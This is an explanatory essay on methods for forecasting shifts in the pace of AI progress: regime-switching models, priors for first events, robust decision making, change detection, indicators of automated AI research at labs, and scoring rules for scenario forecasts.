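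Hamilton (2014), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, explains a simple version with two states, in which

growth this quarter = average growth in the current state + random noise.

A transition probability gives the chance of moving from one state to another. It depends only on the current state, so an expansion that has lasted eight years is no more likely to end than one that began last quarter. Fitting the model to output figures from 1947 to 2004 gives these estimates:

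| | Expansion | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth, yearly rate | 4.6% | −0.5% |
| Chance of continuing next quarter | 92% | 74% |
| Average length implied by that chance | 12.5 quarters | 3.8 quarters |

The model never saw the official dates of American recessions, yet economists who use those dates get similar numbers.

To use the model, an economist updates the probability of a recession each quarter. Suppose she was 90 percent sure last quarter that the economy was expanding. Before seeing any new data, she puts the chance of a recession this quarter at

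0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 74% ≈ 15%.

She then learns that output shrank at an annual rate of 3 percent. Given the usual noise, that figure is about ten times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, so the probability of a recession rises to about 63 percent. Her growth forecast for the next quarter falls to about 2 percent, roughly halfway between the two averages.

The model adds little to forecasts even when the data include plenty of recessions. In *Business-Cycle Analysis With a Markov-Switching Model*, Goodwin (1993) applied it to eight developed economies and found only marginal improvements over standard models without regimes.

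### Why one change of pace is not enough

Hamilton's method needs data that enter each state several times. Epoch AI's capabilities index has one trend break, in April 2024, with about 28 months of data before it and 20 months after it. One ending in 28 months suggests that the slow regime had a 1-in-28 chance of ending each month. This is very weak evidence, because the 95 percent interval for the slow regime's average length runs from eight months to 92 years.

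The fast regime has not ended in these data, so the best-fitting probability of leaving it is zero. With that estimate, the model predicts fast progress forever. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, considers it more prudent to assume that a regime can change back, but the data contain no example of a return, so the forecaster has to choose its probability herself.

A third regime, faster than either, causes a different problem because a model with two states gives it a probability of zero. Song and Woźniak (2020), in *Markov Switching*, describe the transition matrix, which gives the probability of each state in the next period, given the current state. With only two states, these probabilities add up to 100 percent, and no amount of data can raise the third regime's probability above zero until the forecaster adds another state to the model.

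She could instead let the chance of switching depend on something observable, such as spending on computer chips. Hamilton warns that there are often too few switches to estimate such a relationship accurately. For the same reason, most economists who use these models assume only two or three regimes.

### Methods that recover quickly

Some economists accept that most breaks will surprise them and look for methods that recover quickly. In *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, Clements and Hendry (1996) argued that some models may offer more protection than others against unforeseen breaks.

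The most damaging break is a location shift, in which the average that a series keeps returning to moves to a new value. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) show in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that even a perfect model of the past fails after such a shift. It keeps predicting a return to the old average, so its forecasts are wrong in the same direction every time. Leaving out relevant variables does less harm. It makes forecasts less precise, but not consistently too high or too low as long as the averages stay the same.

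A trend break in AI is a location shift in yearly gains. Suppose an index gains about 8 points a year for ten years and then 16 points a year, and three forecasters predict each year's gain. One uses the average of all past gains, and another assumes that last year's gain will repeat. The third takes the midpoint between her own last forecast and last year's gain, a simple form of exponential smoothing. Ignoring random variation, they would predict:

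| Year after the break | Actual gain | Average of all past gains | Exponential smoothing | Last year's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 8.7 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 9.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 6 | 16 | 10.7 | 15.8 | 16 |

The forecaster who repeats last year's gain recovers after one year. Intercept correction, which adds the latest error to the next forecast, would work just as quickly. If the first forecaster had stuck to her original prediction of 8, adding her 8-point error would have raised the next forecast to 16.

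Castle and colleagues compare these methods to insurance, because they make forecasts less precise when nothing has changed. If yearly gains typically vary by 2 points around a constant average, forecasting with the long average gives a typical error of 2.1 points, compared with 2.3 for exponential smoothing and 2.8 for last year's gain. The extra error is worth accepting if breaks of 8 points are likely. Smoothing seems a good compromise, and they note that a similar method does well in forecasting competitions.

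The fastest method, repeating the last gain, can also produce large errors. If an index jumps by 60 points in one year and then goes back to gaining 10, the method will predict 60 and miss by 50. It suits a lasting trend break but not a discontinuity, and forecasters often can't tell from one unusual result which has occurred.

None of the three forecasters predicted the break. A five-year forecast made by any of them just before it would have been 40 points too low. These methods are useful for revising a forecast every few months, but they don't help much when a planner needs a probability for 2030 today.

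### Drawing new regimes from old ones

Forecasting beyond the next break requires some idea of what could follow it. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, proposed learning this from past breaks. Each regime has its own parameters, such as an average and a typical amount of noise. They assume that every regime's parameters come from one underlying distribution, estimate that distribution from past regimes, and draw the parameters of future regimes from it. A new regime can therefore differ from all earlier ones, unlike the recessions in Hamilton's model, which return to the same regime each time.

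The forecast then combines the case where the current regime lasts until the target date with the case where at least one break happens first and the series follows newly drawn parameters. The second case counts for more in longer forecasts because a break has more time to happen. If a break has a 1 percent chance each month, the current regime has a 55 percent chance of lasting five years.

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), an earlier version of the paper, tested the method on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. Data from 1947 to 1997 contained six breaks, and so seven regimes. Using only these data, Pesaran and colleagues forecast the rate for each month from 1998 to 2002. Their typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole earlier period without breaks and 2.00 for one fitted to the latest five years.

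Interest rates dropped sharply after 2000. In 2001 and 2002, about two-thirds of the actual rates fell in the extreme tails of the forecasts that assumed no new break, while none fell in the tails of the forecasts that allowed for one. But the forecasts that allowed for a break also had wider ranges, which made them more likely to include the actual rates. All sixty forecasts started from the same month, so they amount to one successful test.

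AI has far fewer regimes to learn from. Epoch AI's index has had only two, with gains of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year. If regimes' growth rates follow a normal distribution, these two values put the 90 percent range for the next regime's growth at −27 to 51 points a year. The negative part of that range is impossible, since the best score achieved so far can't fall. With seven past regimes that varied by the same amount, the range would be about 1 to 22 points a year.

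The method's main weakness is its assumption that future regimes will resemble past ones, and having more past regimes to study would not remove it. The assumption is reasonable for interest rates, which central banks have raised and lowered for decades, but doubtful for a regime in which AI systems do most AI research, because people did most of that work in every earlier regime. The method can still set a useful minimum standard for forecasts. If past growth rates varied a lot, a forecaster who expects the present rate to last until 2030 should explain why.

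### The chance of a first event

If an event has never happened, a forecaster can start with a prior, a distribution that describes how likely she believes the event is before she looks at the record. She then updates it using the years in which the event didn't happen.

Suppose ten years have passed without the event and she wants the chance that it will happen at least once in the next five. She might start with a uniform prior, which treats every yearly chance from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The uneventful years make high chances much less credible. After n such years, the chance of at least one event in the next m years is

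m ÷ (1 + n + m) = 5 ÷ 16 ≈ 31%.

She might instead use the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on chances near 0 and 100 percent. Statisticians like it because it gives consistent results whether they work with probabilities or with odds. Each further year without the event now makes the next such year a little more likely, and the chance of at least one event is

1 − (10.5/11 × 11.5/12 × 12.5/13 × 13.5/14 × 14.5/15) ≈ 18%.

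The data are identical, so the 13-percentage-point difference comes entirely from the prior. Both priors are standard choices for someone who claims to know nothing in advance.

The gap between the two priors shrinks slowly as years pass without the event. After a hundred such years, the five-year chance is 4.7 percent with the uniform prior and 2.4 percent with the Jeffreys prior, still about a factor of two apart. Uneventful years are strong evidence against a high yearly chance, but they do little to distinguish between low ones. Ten years without the event would almost never happen if the yearly chance were 50 percent, but would happen 90 percent of the time if it were 1 percent and 99 percent of the time if it were 0.1 percent.

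The prior matters much less when there are events to count. Pesaran and colleagues used the Jeffreys prior for the chance that an interest-rate regime would last another month. Their data had six breaks in about six hundred months, and their results barely changed when they tried other priors.

### Choosing a reference class

Both priors are implausible for an ambitious technology. The uniform prior implies a 50 percent chance of success in the first year of trying. Researchers founded the field of artificial intelligence at a workshop in 1956, and it would have been absurd to give them that chance of building human-level AI by 1957.

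Tom Davidson, who later built the model of AI automating AI research, addressed this in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He kept the updating rule but chose the chance of success in the first year by looking at comparable efforts. If that chance is p, the formula becomes

m ÷ (1/p − 1 + n + m).

The uniform prior is the special case where p is one half. Davidson's preferred value for AGI was about 1 in 300, within a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. From 1956 to 2020 is 64 years, so the chance of AGI in the following sixteen years would be

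16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16) ≈ 4%.

With 1 in 100 it would be 9 percent, and with 1 in 1,000 about 1.5 percent.

The estimate now depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that counts as comparable. Davidson considered several, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build and famous mathematical conjectures. Such a class can easily include too many successes, because people remember them better than failures. Suppose researchers pursued twenty technologies. Ten were achieved after a combined 300 years of work, and the other ten have not been achieved after a combined 700 years. Counting only the successes gives an estimated yearly chance of 1 in 30, whereas counting all twenty gives 1 in 100.

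The definition of the event also determines which cases are comparable. A forecaster who defines rapid AI progress as one huge jump can start from AI Impacts' rate of about 1 percent per decade for a single measure. One who defines it as a change of pace should start much higher, since 15 of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied had such a change.

She must also decide what counts as an attempt. Davidson tried versions in which the chance of success depends on research effort or computing power instead of calendar time. The choice makes a large difference when a field is growing. If AI researchers put in as much effort between 2020 and 2036 as in all previous years, those sixteen years would count as 64 further attempts, and the same formula would give 15 percent instead of 4 percent. Davidson's overall estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8 percent, with a range of 1 to 18 percent.

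A forecaster who can't choose between reference classes can use several and adjust their weights as evidence accumulates. Suppose one class implied a 1 in 30 chance of AGI in the first year and another implied 1 in 300, and she had given them equal weight in 1956. The 64 years without AGI would have been much less likely under the first, so its weight would have fallen to 27 percent by 2020. The combined chance of AGI in the next sixteen years would be 7 percent. This is better than picking one class, although she still has to decide which classes to include.

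These calculations leave out almost everything specific about AI. They count 2020 as one more year without AGI, whether that year's systems were close to AGI or far from it. The resulting prior is therefore a starting point, and evidence about actual AI systems should be able to change it substantially. It is most useful as a check on confident claims. Someone who puts the chance of a new regime in the next decade at 90 percent, or at one in a million, needs strong evidence from outside the record.

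### Are these numbers false precision?

For the ten uneventful years in the earlier example, the five-year chance was 31 percent with a uniform prior and 18 percent with a Jeffreys prior. With Davidson's 1 in 300, it would be 1.6 percent. A sceptic can fairly question whether a method that gives all three answers is informative. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. Planners now speak of deep uncertainty when experts can't agree on the odds or on which model to use. On this view, a forecast of 18 percent is worse than none because it presents uncertainty as risk. The critics of probabilities for climate scenarios had a similar worry.

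The usual reply goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who argued in the 1920s that people's choices reveal how likely they think things are. A government that turns down a £200 million plan to prevent a £2 billion loss is acting as if the loss had less than a 10 percent chance of happening, even if it refuses to state a probability.

The reply is right about the government, but its supporters sometimes overstate what it proves. Turning down the plan shows only that the government treats the chance as below 10 percent. The government could have in mind 1 percent, 9 percent, or the whole range between them.

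People can also make choices that fit no single probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think black is less likely than red. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely than red. Both times, they are avoiding the bet with unknown odds. Some decision theorists call this a mistake, while others think it is a sensible response to ignorance.

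So the sceptic has a good case against publishing 18 percent on its own, but not against publishing the range of 2 to 31 percent with the assumptions behind each end.

### Decisions that don't need exact probabilities

Robust decision making starts from the decision instead of the forecast. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts simulate a proposed policy under thousands of combinations of assumptions, without first estimating how likely each combination is. They look for the conditions in which the policy does badly and try to revise it to do better in them. They then ask how likely the remaining bad conditions would have to be for another policy to be better.

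A common measure of how badly a policy does is regret, the difference between its result and the best result available in the same scenario. Suppose the invented ministry that worries about call-centre jobs has three options, with these total costs in billions of pounds:

| Option | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 4 | 20 | 14 |
| Start a small retraining programme that can expand | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
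| Start a full programme now | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The small programme is the cheapest option only in the moderate scenario, but in the others it costs at most £3 billion more than the best option. If the moderate scenario has a 35 percent chance, the small programme has the lowest average cost whenever the probability of rapid progress is between about 2.5 and 54 percent. Forecasters who put that probability at 5 percent and at 30 percent could therefore still agree on what the ministry should do.

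This result depends much less on probabilities than an ordinary forecast does, but someone still has to judge that the chance of rapid progress is above 2.5 percent. If credible estimates ranged from 1.6 to 31 percent, as they did for the five-year event, there would still be some case for waiting.

The result also depends on which scenarios the ministry considers likely enough to include. Suppose an adviser adds a catastrophe that would cost £200 billion if the ministry waited, £150 billion with the small programme and £100 billion with the full one. The largest regrets become £100 billion, £50 billion and £6 billion. A ministry minimising its largest regret would then switch to the full programme, whether the catastrophe's probability was 10 percent or one in a billion.

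The £9 billion cost of the small programme under rapid progress also depends on the ministry expanding it in time. If officials recognised the change two years late, the cost might be closer to the £20 billion of doing nothing, and the full programme could become the safer choice.

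## How can a shift be noticed while it is happening?

A ministry that starts with a small retraining programme and plans to expand it later has to notice in time that the pace of AI progress has changed. It needs a rule for revising its scenario probabilities as evidence arrives, and a way to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

### Updating the scenario probabilities

The forecaster uses Bayes' rule to revise the probability of each scenario. Each probability is multiplied by the chance of seeing the evidence if that scenario is true, and the products are then rescaled to add up to 100 percent.

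Suppose she starts with the economists' probabilities from the survey by Karger and colleagues, rounded to 39, 47 and 14 percent. Her indicator is an AI system completing a three-week software project without help by the end of 2027. She puts the chance of that at 5 percent if progress is slow, 20 percent if it is moderate and 60 percent if it is rapid. If the indicator then appears, the calculation is:

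| Scenario | Before | Chance of the indicator | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 5% | 1.95% | 9.9% |
| Moderate | 47% | 20% | 9.40% | 47.6% |
| Rapid | 14% | 60% | 8.40% | 42.5% |
| All | 100% | | 19.75% | 100% |

If the indicator appears, the probability of rapid progress triples to about 43 percent, with most of the increase coming from the slow scenario. The probability of the moderate scenario hardly changes, because the indicator was about as likely in that scenario as overall. If 2027 ends without the indicator, the same rule gives about 46 percent for slow progress, 47 percent for moderate and 7 percent for rapid.

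The overall forecast can change as the scenarios become more or less likely, even if the forecast within each scenario stays the same. In the example of the invented ministry, the chances of large call-centre job losses stay at 4, 20 and 60 percent in the three scenarios, while the overall chance rises from 19 to 35 percent.

The result depends on the three chances in the middle column, which are judgements. If the forecaster had chosen 10, 20 and 40 percent, the probability of rapid progress would have risen only to 30 percent. She should write the chances down before the evidence arrives, because afterwards she could easily convince herself that she had expected it all along.

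### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a second indicator appears, a record score on a difficult programming test, and the forecaster gives it the same chances of 5, 20 and 60 percent. Applying the rule again raises the probability of rapid progress from 43 to 72 percent. But a system that can finish a three-week project will probably do well on the test whichever scenario is true. Given the first indicator, the chances of the second might be 70, 80 and 90 percent, and the probability of rapid progress then rises only to 46 percent.

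Counting the evidence twice could lead the ministry to choose a more expensive programme. At a probability of 46 percent, the small retraining programme is still the cheapest of its three options, costing £5.6 billion on average against £6 billion for the full programme. At 72 percent, the small programme's average cost would be £7.3 billion, so the ministry would switch to the full programme without good reason.

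Most indicators of AI progress overlap. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon both rely heavily on software tasks. When a laboratory gives its staff a better coding agent, the hours that agents work, the code they write and the productivity that staff report can all rise. A forecaster therefore has to judge how surprising each new indicator would be to someone who had already seen the others.

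### Detecting a change in pace

Some evidence arrives as a stream of scores, each of which means little alone. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a test for such data, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which adds up small surpluses until they become hard to dismiss. After each new observation x, the running total becomes

S = max(0, previous S + x − k),

where k is usually halfway between the old average and the new one that the forecaster wants to detect. The test raises an alarm when S passes a chosen threshold.

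Suppose a company releases one model a quarter, and each scores on average 4 points higher than the last, with a standard deviation of 4. To check whether the average gain has doubled to 8, a forecaster sets k to 6, halfway between 4 and 8. Each quarter, the forecaster subtracts k from the gain and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to 0 if it falls below 0. If the next four gains are 5, 9, 7 and 12 points, the total is 0, 3, 4 and then 10. With a threshold of 8, the alarm comes in the fourth quarter.

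A lower threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms. If the quarterly variations are independent and follow a normal distribution, the averages are roughly:

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay after a real doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 3 years | 8 months |
| 8 points | 10 years | 13 months |
| 12 points | 30 years | 19 months |

The best threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed shift would do. A forecaster who only plans to look more closely after an alarm can accept one false alarm every three years, but a government that would pass emergency laws probably can't. Watching more measures also produces more false alarms. Ten unrelated measures, each with one false alarm per decade, together produce about one a year.

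The delays are long because the test needs several observations and AI companies release few important models. A factory that weighed a packet every minute would detect a shift of the same relative size in about four minutes, but four quarterly model releases take a year. Testing one model many times makes its score more accurate but doesn't add a later point to the trend. Monthly releases would shorten the delay by less than a factor of three, because each model would bring a smaller gain, which is harder to distinguish from noise.

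Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the company's pace rose by 30 percent instead of doubling, a test tuned to that change, with one false alarm per decade, would take nearly four years on average to detect it. A 30 percent rise is the low end of METR's range for the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

### Which indicators give early warning?

Benchmark scores measure the results of research. An indicator that measures the research itself could move earlier, but usually fewer people can see it.

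| Indicator | When it would move | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Work done by AI agents in a laboratory | Possibly months before the models it helps to build | The laboratory |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | Possibly months before those models | The laboratory |
| AI completes multi-week software projects alone | When the capability exists | The developer, then outside testers |
| Time horizons double faster | After several models | Anyone, once METR publishes |
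| Pace of progress doubles and stays there | Months after the change | The laboratory and reviewers it admits |
| Productivity and employment statistics | Perhaps years after the capability | Anyone |

In RAND's review, Sarma and colleagues propose reassessing scenarios in which AGI is a long way off if AI completes multi-week software projects by itself or "substantially" automates more than half of AI research. They regard automated research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI could transform society by the late 2020s, and recommend following several imperfect signals as they come in.

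The same review cautions against treating indicators as trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated tests meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of these events. People disagree about what it means when AI reaches a threshold, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully specify beforehand. These are good reasons not to write an emergency law that takes effect at a certain score, but much weaker reasons not to promise to recalculate the scenario probabilities at that score. Recalculating takes little work, and promising it in advance makes it harder to explain away an awkward result.

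The right indicator also depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on demonstrated capabilities, which requires testing before release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. They would base help for workers on job losses and wages, but governments would have to prepare the retraining places and benefit systems years in advance.

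The AI Futures Project's model includes further markers of a shift. The doubling time of time horizons is the easiest to follow. An Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff, would be much stronger evidence, but it might exist inside a laboratory for months before outsiders could confirm it. Planners who waited for it would also have less time to act.

People also use the dated events in the group's *AI 2027* scenario as markers. METR found a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz considers several months ahead of that scenario. The comparison is loose because the multiplier in *AI 2027* is how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, while METR's figure describes the growth of models' scores from all causes.

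### How much of AI research does AI do?

Anthropic publishes an index of automated research that uses a scale from Epoch AI. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from level 0, where AI is not involved, to level 5, where AI works with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development was at level 4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

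Whether this reading sets off RAND's second trigger depends on how "substantially" is defined. By August, AI had far exceeded the 50 percent mark if level 3 counts, but was only about halfway to it if level 4 is required. Anyone who adopts the trigger has to choose the level first.

The rise from under 1 to 26 percent may also make the change look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to level 4. The average level would show the size of the improvement better than the share of tasks that reach level 4.

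Anthropic used its own models for much of the work of measuring how automated its AI research and development is. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. It used Claude to examine how people and AI carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models to rate the automation. If these raters tend to overstate Claude's contribution, every edition of the index could repeat the error. An outside team could check for this by rating a random sample of the tasks by hand.

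OpenAI publishes a wider set of measures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents worked fewer hours in total than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.

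OpenAI warns that such figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Computing power also grew, which could explain some of the extra experiments. Overall progress probably won't rise as fast as agent use. Hours are a particularly poor measure of output because an agent can spend them on a failed approach. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic also logged more total hours than people from March 2026, but spent around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input.

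Success rates are more informative. OpenAI found that its agents' success rate on tasks researchers gave them generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI nevertheless announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. These measures are good evidence that AI was doing more of the work, but they don't show how much faster research was going.

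Staff surveys are a more direct way to gauge speed. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive on average, twice their estimate for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier risk report by Anthropic, cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Even an accurate figure for individual workers would probably overstate the gain for the whole laboratory, as with the engineers' earlier fourfold estimate.

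### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. This is closer to what forecasters want to know than any count of agent hours, but a lasting doubling takes time to establish. If the pace doubled overnight and the company averaged its progress over the past twelve months, the average would be only 1.5 times the old pace after six months and would take a full year to reach double.

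*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026 in an amended prospectus. The company said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because one concerns a released model and the other the company's direction. Anthropic avoided some of the delay in the test by using a forecast, but outsiders cannot easily check that forecast.

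In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If this threshold is the same test that Anthropic's announcement refers to, the announcement may have come almost four months late.

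The evidence that Anthropic's pace of improvement has doubled is weaker than METR's central estimate of 1.9 suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR says the lower result may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain.

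METR's work is the closest to an independent assessment. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and took no payment from the company, though it used free access to the company's models. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence Anthropic removed before publication had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw that evidence might have reached a different figure.

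The other readings come from laboratories measuring themselves, and laboratories have incentives to make their progress look either faster or slower. ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like rapid progress. A company that fears regulation might prefer its research to look slower. RAND's review recommends standard measures across the industry, but notes that a laboratory may not want to publish them unless its competitors do too. Until laboratories publish standard measures, a forecaster can learn more from changes in one laboratory's figures, provided its method stays the same, than from comparing laboratories.

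### What outsiders miss

Anthropic finished training three models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. According to The Indian Express, none of them was public when METR described them on 5 November, so someone who tracked only released models was missing more than three months of results. At twice the old pace, AI would make as much progress in that time as it previously made in over six months.

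The recent change looks like a steeper slope instead of a single step only when these models are included. Even well-informed people had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Withholding a model has a similar effect. If a laboratory keeps a powerful system private for safety reasons, the public trend flattens while internal progress may continue. When the laboratory later releases a model, all the accumulated gains appear in the trend at once, and the test for a change in pace detects the change long after it happened.

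News of a restriction can mislead in the same way. In August 2026, OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure research environments after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59 percent. But other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed, and the restrictions on Astra did not mean a general slowdown that week.

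A forecaster can allow for secrecy in Bayes' rule. Suppose that in every scenario there is a 50 percent chance that a laboratory would hide the three-week software project until after 2027. The chances of seeing it in public then halve to 2.5, 10 and 30 percent. If it does appear, the update is the same as before, because all three chances shrank by the same factor. If it doesn't, the probability of rapid progress falls from 14 to 11 percent, instead of to 7.

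## How is a scenario forecast scored?

Revising scenario probabilities is worthwhile only if it makes them more accurate, and checking this requires a way to compare them with what happened. Suppose forecaster A gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent, about the same as the surveyed economists. Forecaster B gives 60, 26 and 14 percent. In 2030 a panel decides that progress was rapid. Both forecasters gave that outcome a 14 percent chance, so it isn't obvious that either did better.

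### Three scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecaster's probabilities and the actual outcome into a number. With the three rules below, a lower number is better.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, adds up squared errors over all the scenarios:

Brier score = Σ (p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave a scenario, and o is 1 if that scenario occurred and 0 if it didn't. For A, this is 0.39² + 0.47² + (0.14 − 1)² ≈ 1.11. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. (For yes-or-no questions, many people count only one of the two options, which halves the score.)

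The logarithmic score uses only the probability of the scenario that occurred:

logarithmic score = −ln(p).

The ranked probability score needs scenarios that have a natural order. It adds up squared errors in cumulative probabilities, as *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) sets out:

ranked probability score = Σ (P − O)².

Here P is the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below a cut-off, and O is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. Three scenarios have two cut-offs, one between slow and moderate and one between moderate and rapid. A gave a 39 percent probability to progress below the first cut-off and 86 percent to progress below the second. Progress was rapid, so O is 0 at both cut-offs, and A's score is 0.39² + 0.86² ≈ 0.89.

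| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Logarithmic score | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.89 | 1.10 |

### Why honest answers score best

All three rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets her best average score by reporting what she believes. Suppose she thinks an event has probability q but reports x. Counting one option only, her average Brier score is

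q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the last term, and the term before it is smallest when x equals q. The same holds for each scenario when there are several. The ranked probability score is a sum of Brier scores for yes-or-no questions, such as "Will progress be slow?", so honesty is best there too. With the logarithmic score, reporting x instead of q raises her average penalty by Σ q × ln(q ÷ x), which is zero if every x equals its q and positive otherwise.

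Some scoring rules that look reasonable don't reward honest forecasts. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who believed rapid progress had a 14 percent chance would expect a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 14 percent, but only 0.14 for reporting zero. In a tournament with this rule, forecasters would do best by giving every shift they thought unlikely a probability of zero.

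Many people judge a set of scenarios by whether the one rated most likely came true. For yes-or-no questions, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) shows that forecasters can't expect to improve this score by misstating their probabilities, but the score doesn't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of 50 percent. Someone who gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance would get the same score as someone who gave it 1 percent.

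### Does it matter how far off the forecast was?

B has a worse Brier score than A because squaring penalises B heavily for putting 60 percent on a single wrong scenario. The Brier score ignores the fact that slow progress is further from rapid progress than moderate progress is. If A had swapped its probabilities for slow and moderate progress, giving 47 percent to slow and 39 percent to moderate, its Brier score would still be 1.11, but its ranked probability score would rise from 0.89 to 0.96.

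The ranked probability score is a good choice for ordered scenarios because it penalizes near misses less than distant ones. If progress turns out to be rapid, for example, a government that prepared for moderate progress will already have done some of the necessary work, whereas one that prepared for slow progress will have done very little.

The main objection to the ranked probability score comes from football forecasting. Anthony Constantinou and Norman Fenton recommended the score for match forecasts because a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replied that probability placed on a draw is of no use once the home team has won. In one example, the home team wins, and a forecaster who gave that result 57 percent gets a better score than one who gave it 60 percent, only because the first put more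 of the remaining probability on a draw. Wheatcroft also used bookmakers' odds from 39,343 matches to create pairs of forecasts, one with the true probabilities and one with false ones. The logarithmic score generally picked out the true forecasts more reliably than the other two rules did.

That experiment always included a perfect forecaster, which AI forecasting will never have. As Wheatcroft acknowledges, when every forecast is flawed, proper rules can rank them differently, and the best rule depends on which errors matter most. For a planner, being far off usually matters more than being slightly off. But the ranked probability score only suits scenarios that can be put in order. The British "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", for instance, have the same level of AI capability, so neither comes before the other.

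The logarithmic score separates very small probabilities better than the Brier score does. Suppose one forecaster gave rapid progress a 1 percent chance and another gave it 0.01 percent, and both split the rest equally among the other scenarios. If rapid progress occurs, their Brier scores are 1.47 and 1.50, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. This matters for sudden shifts, because dismissing one as a 1-in-10,000 event is a much worse mistake than calling it a 1-in-100 event. However, a forecaster who gives zero probability to the scenario that occurs gets an infinite penalty, so one careless answer can ruin a long record. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the logarithmic score. Organisers of a scenario forecast could publish it alongside the ranked score.

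### One history gives one outcome

Someone who knew nothing about AI and gave each scenario a probability of one third would have beaten both A and B, with a Brier score of 0.67. If A's probabilities were right, A would average 0.61 over many such forecasts and the equal split would average 0.67. Since 2030 happens only once, the equal split's better score that year doesn't show that it is the better method.

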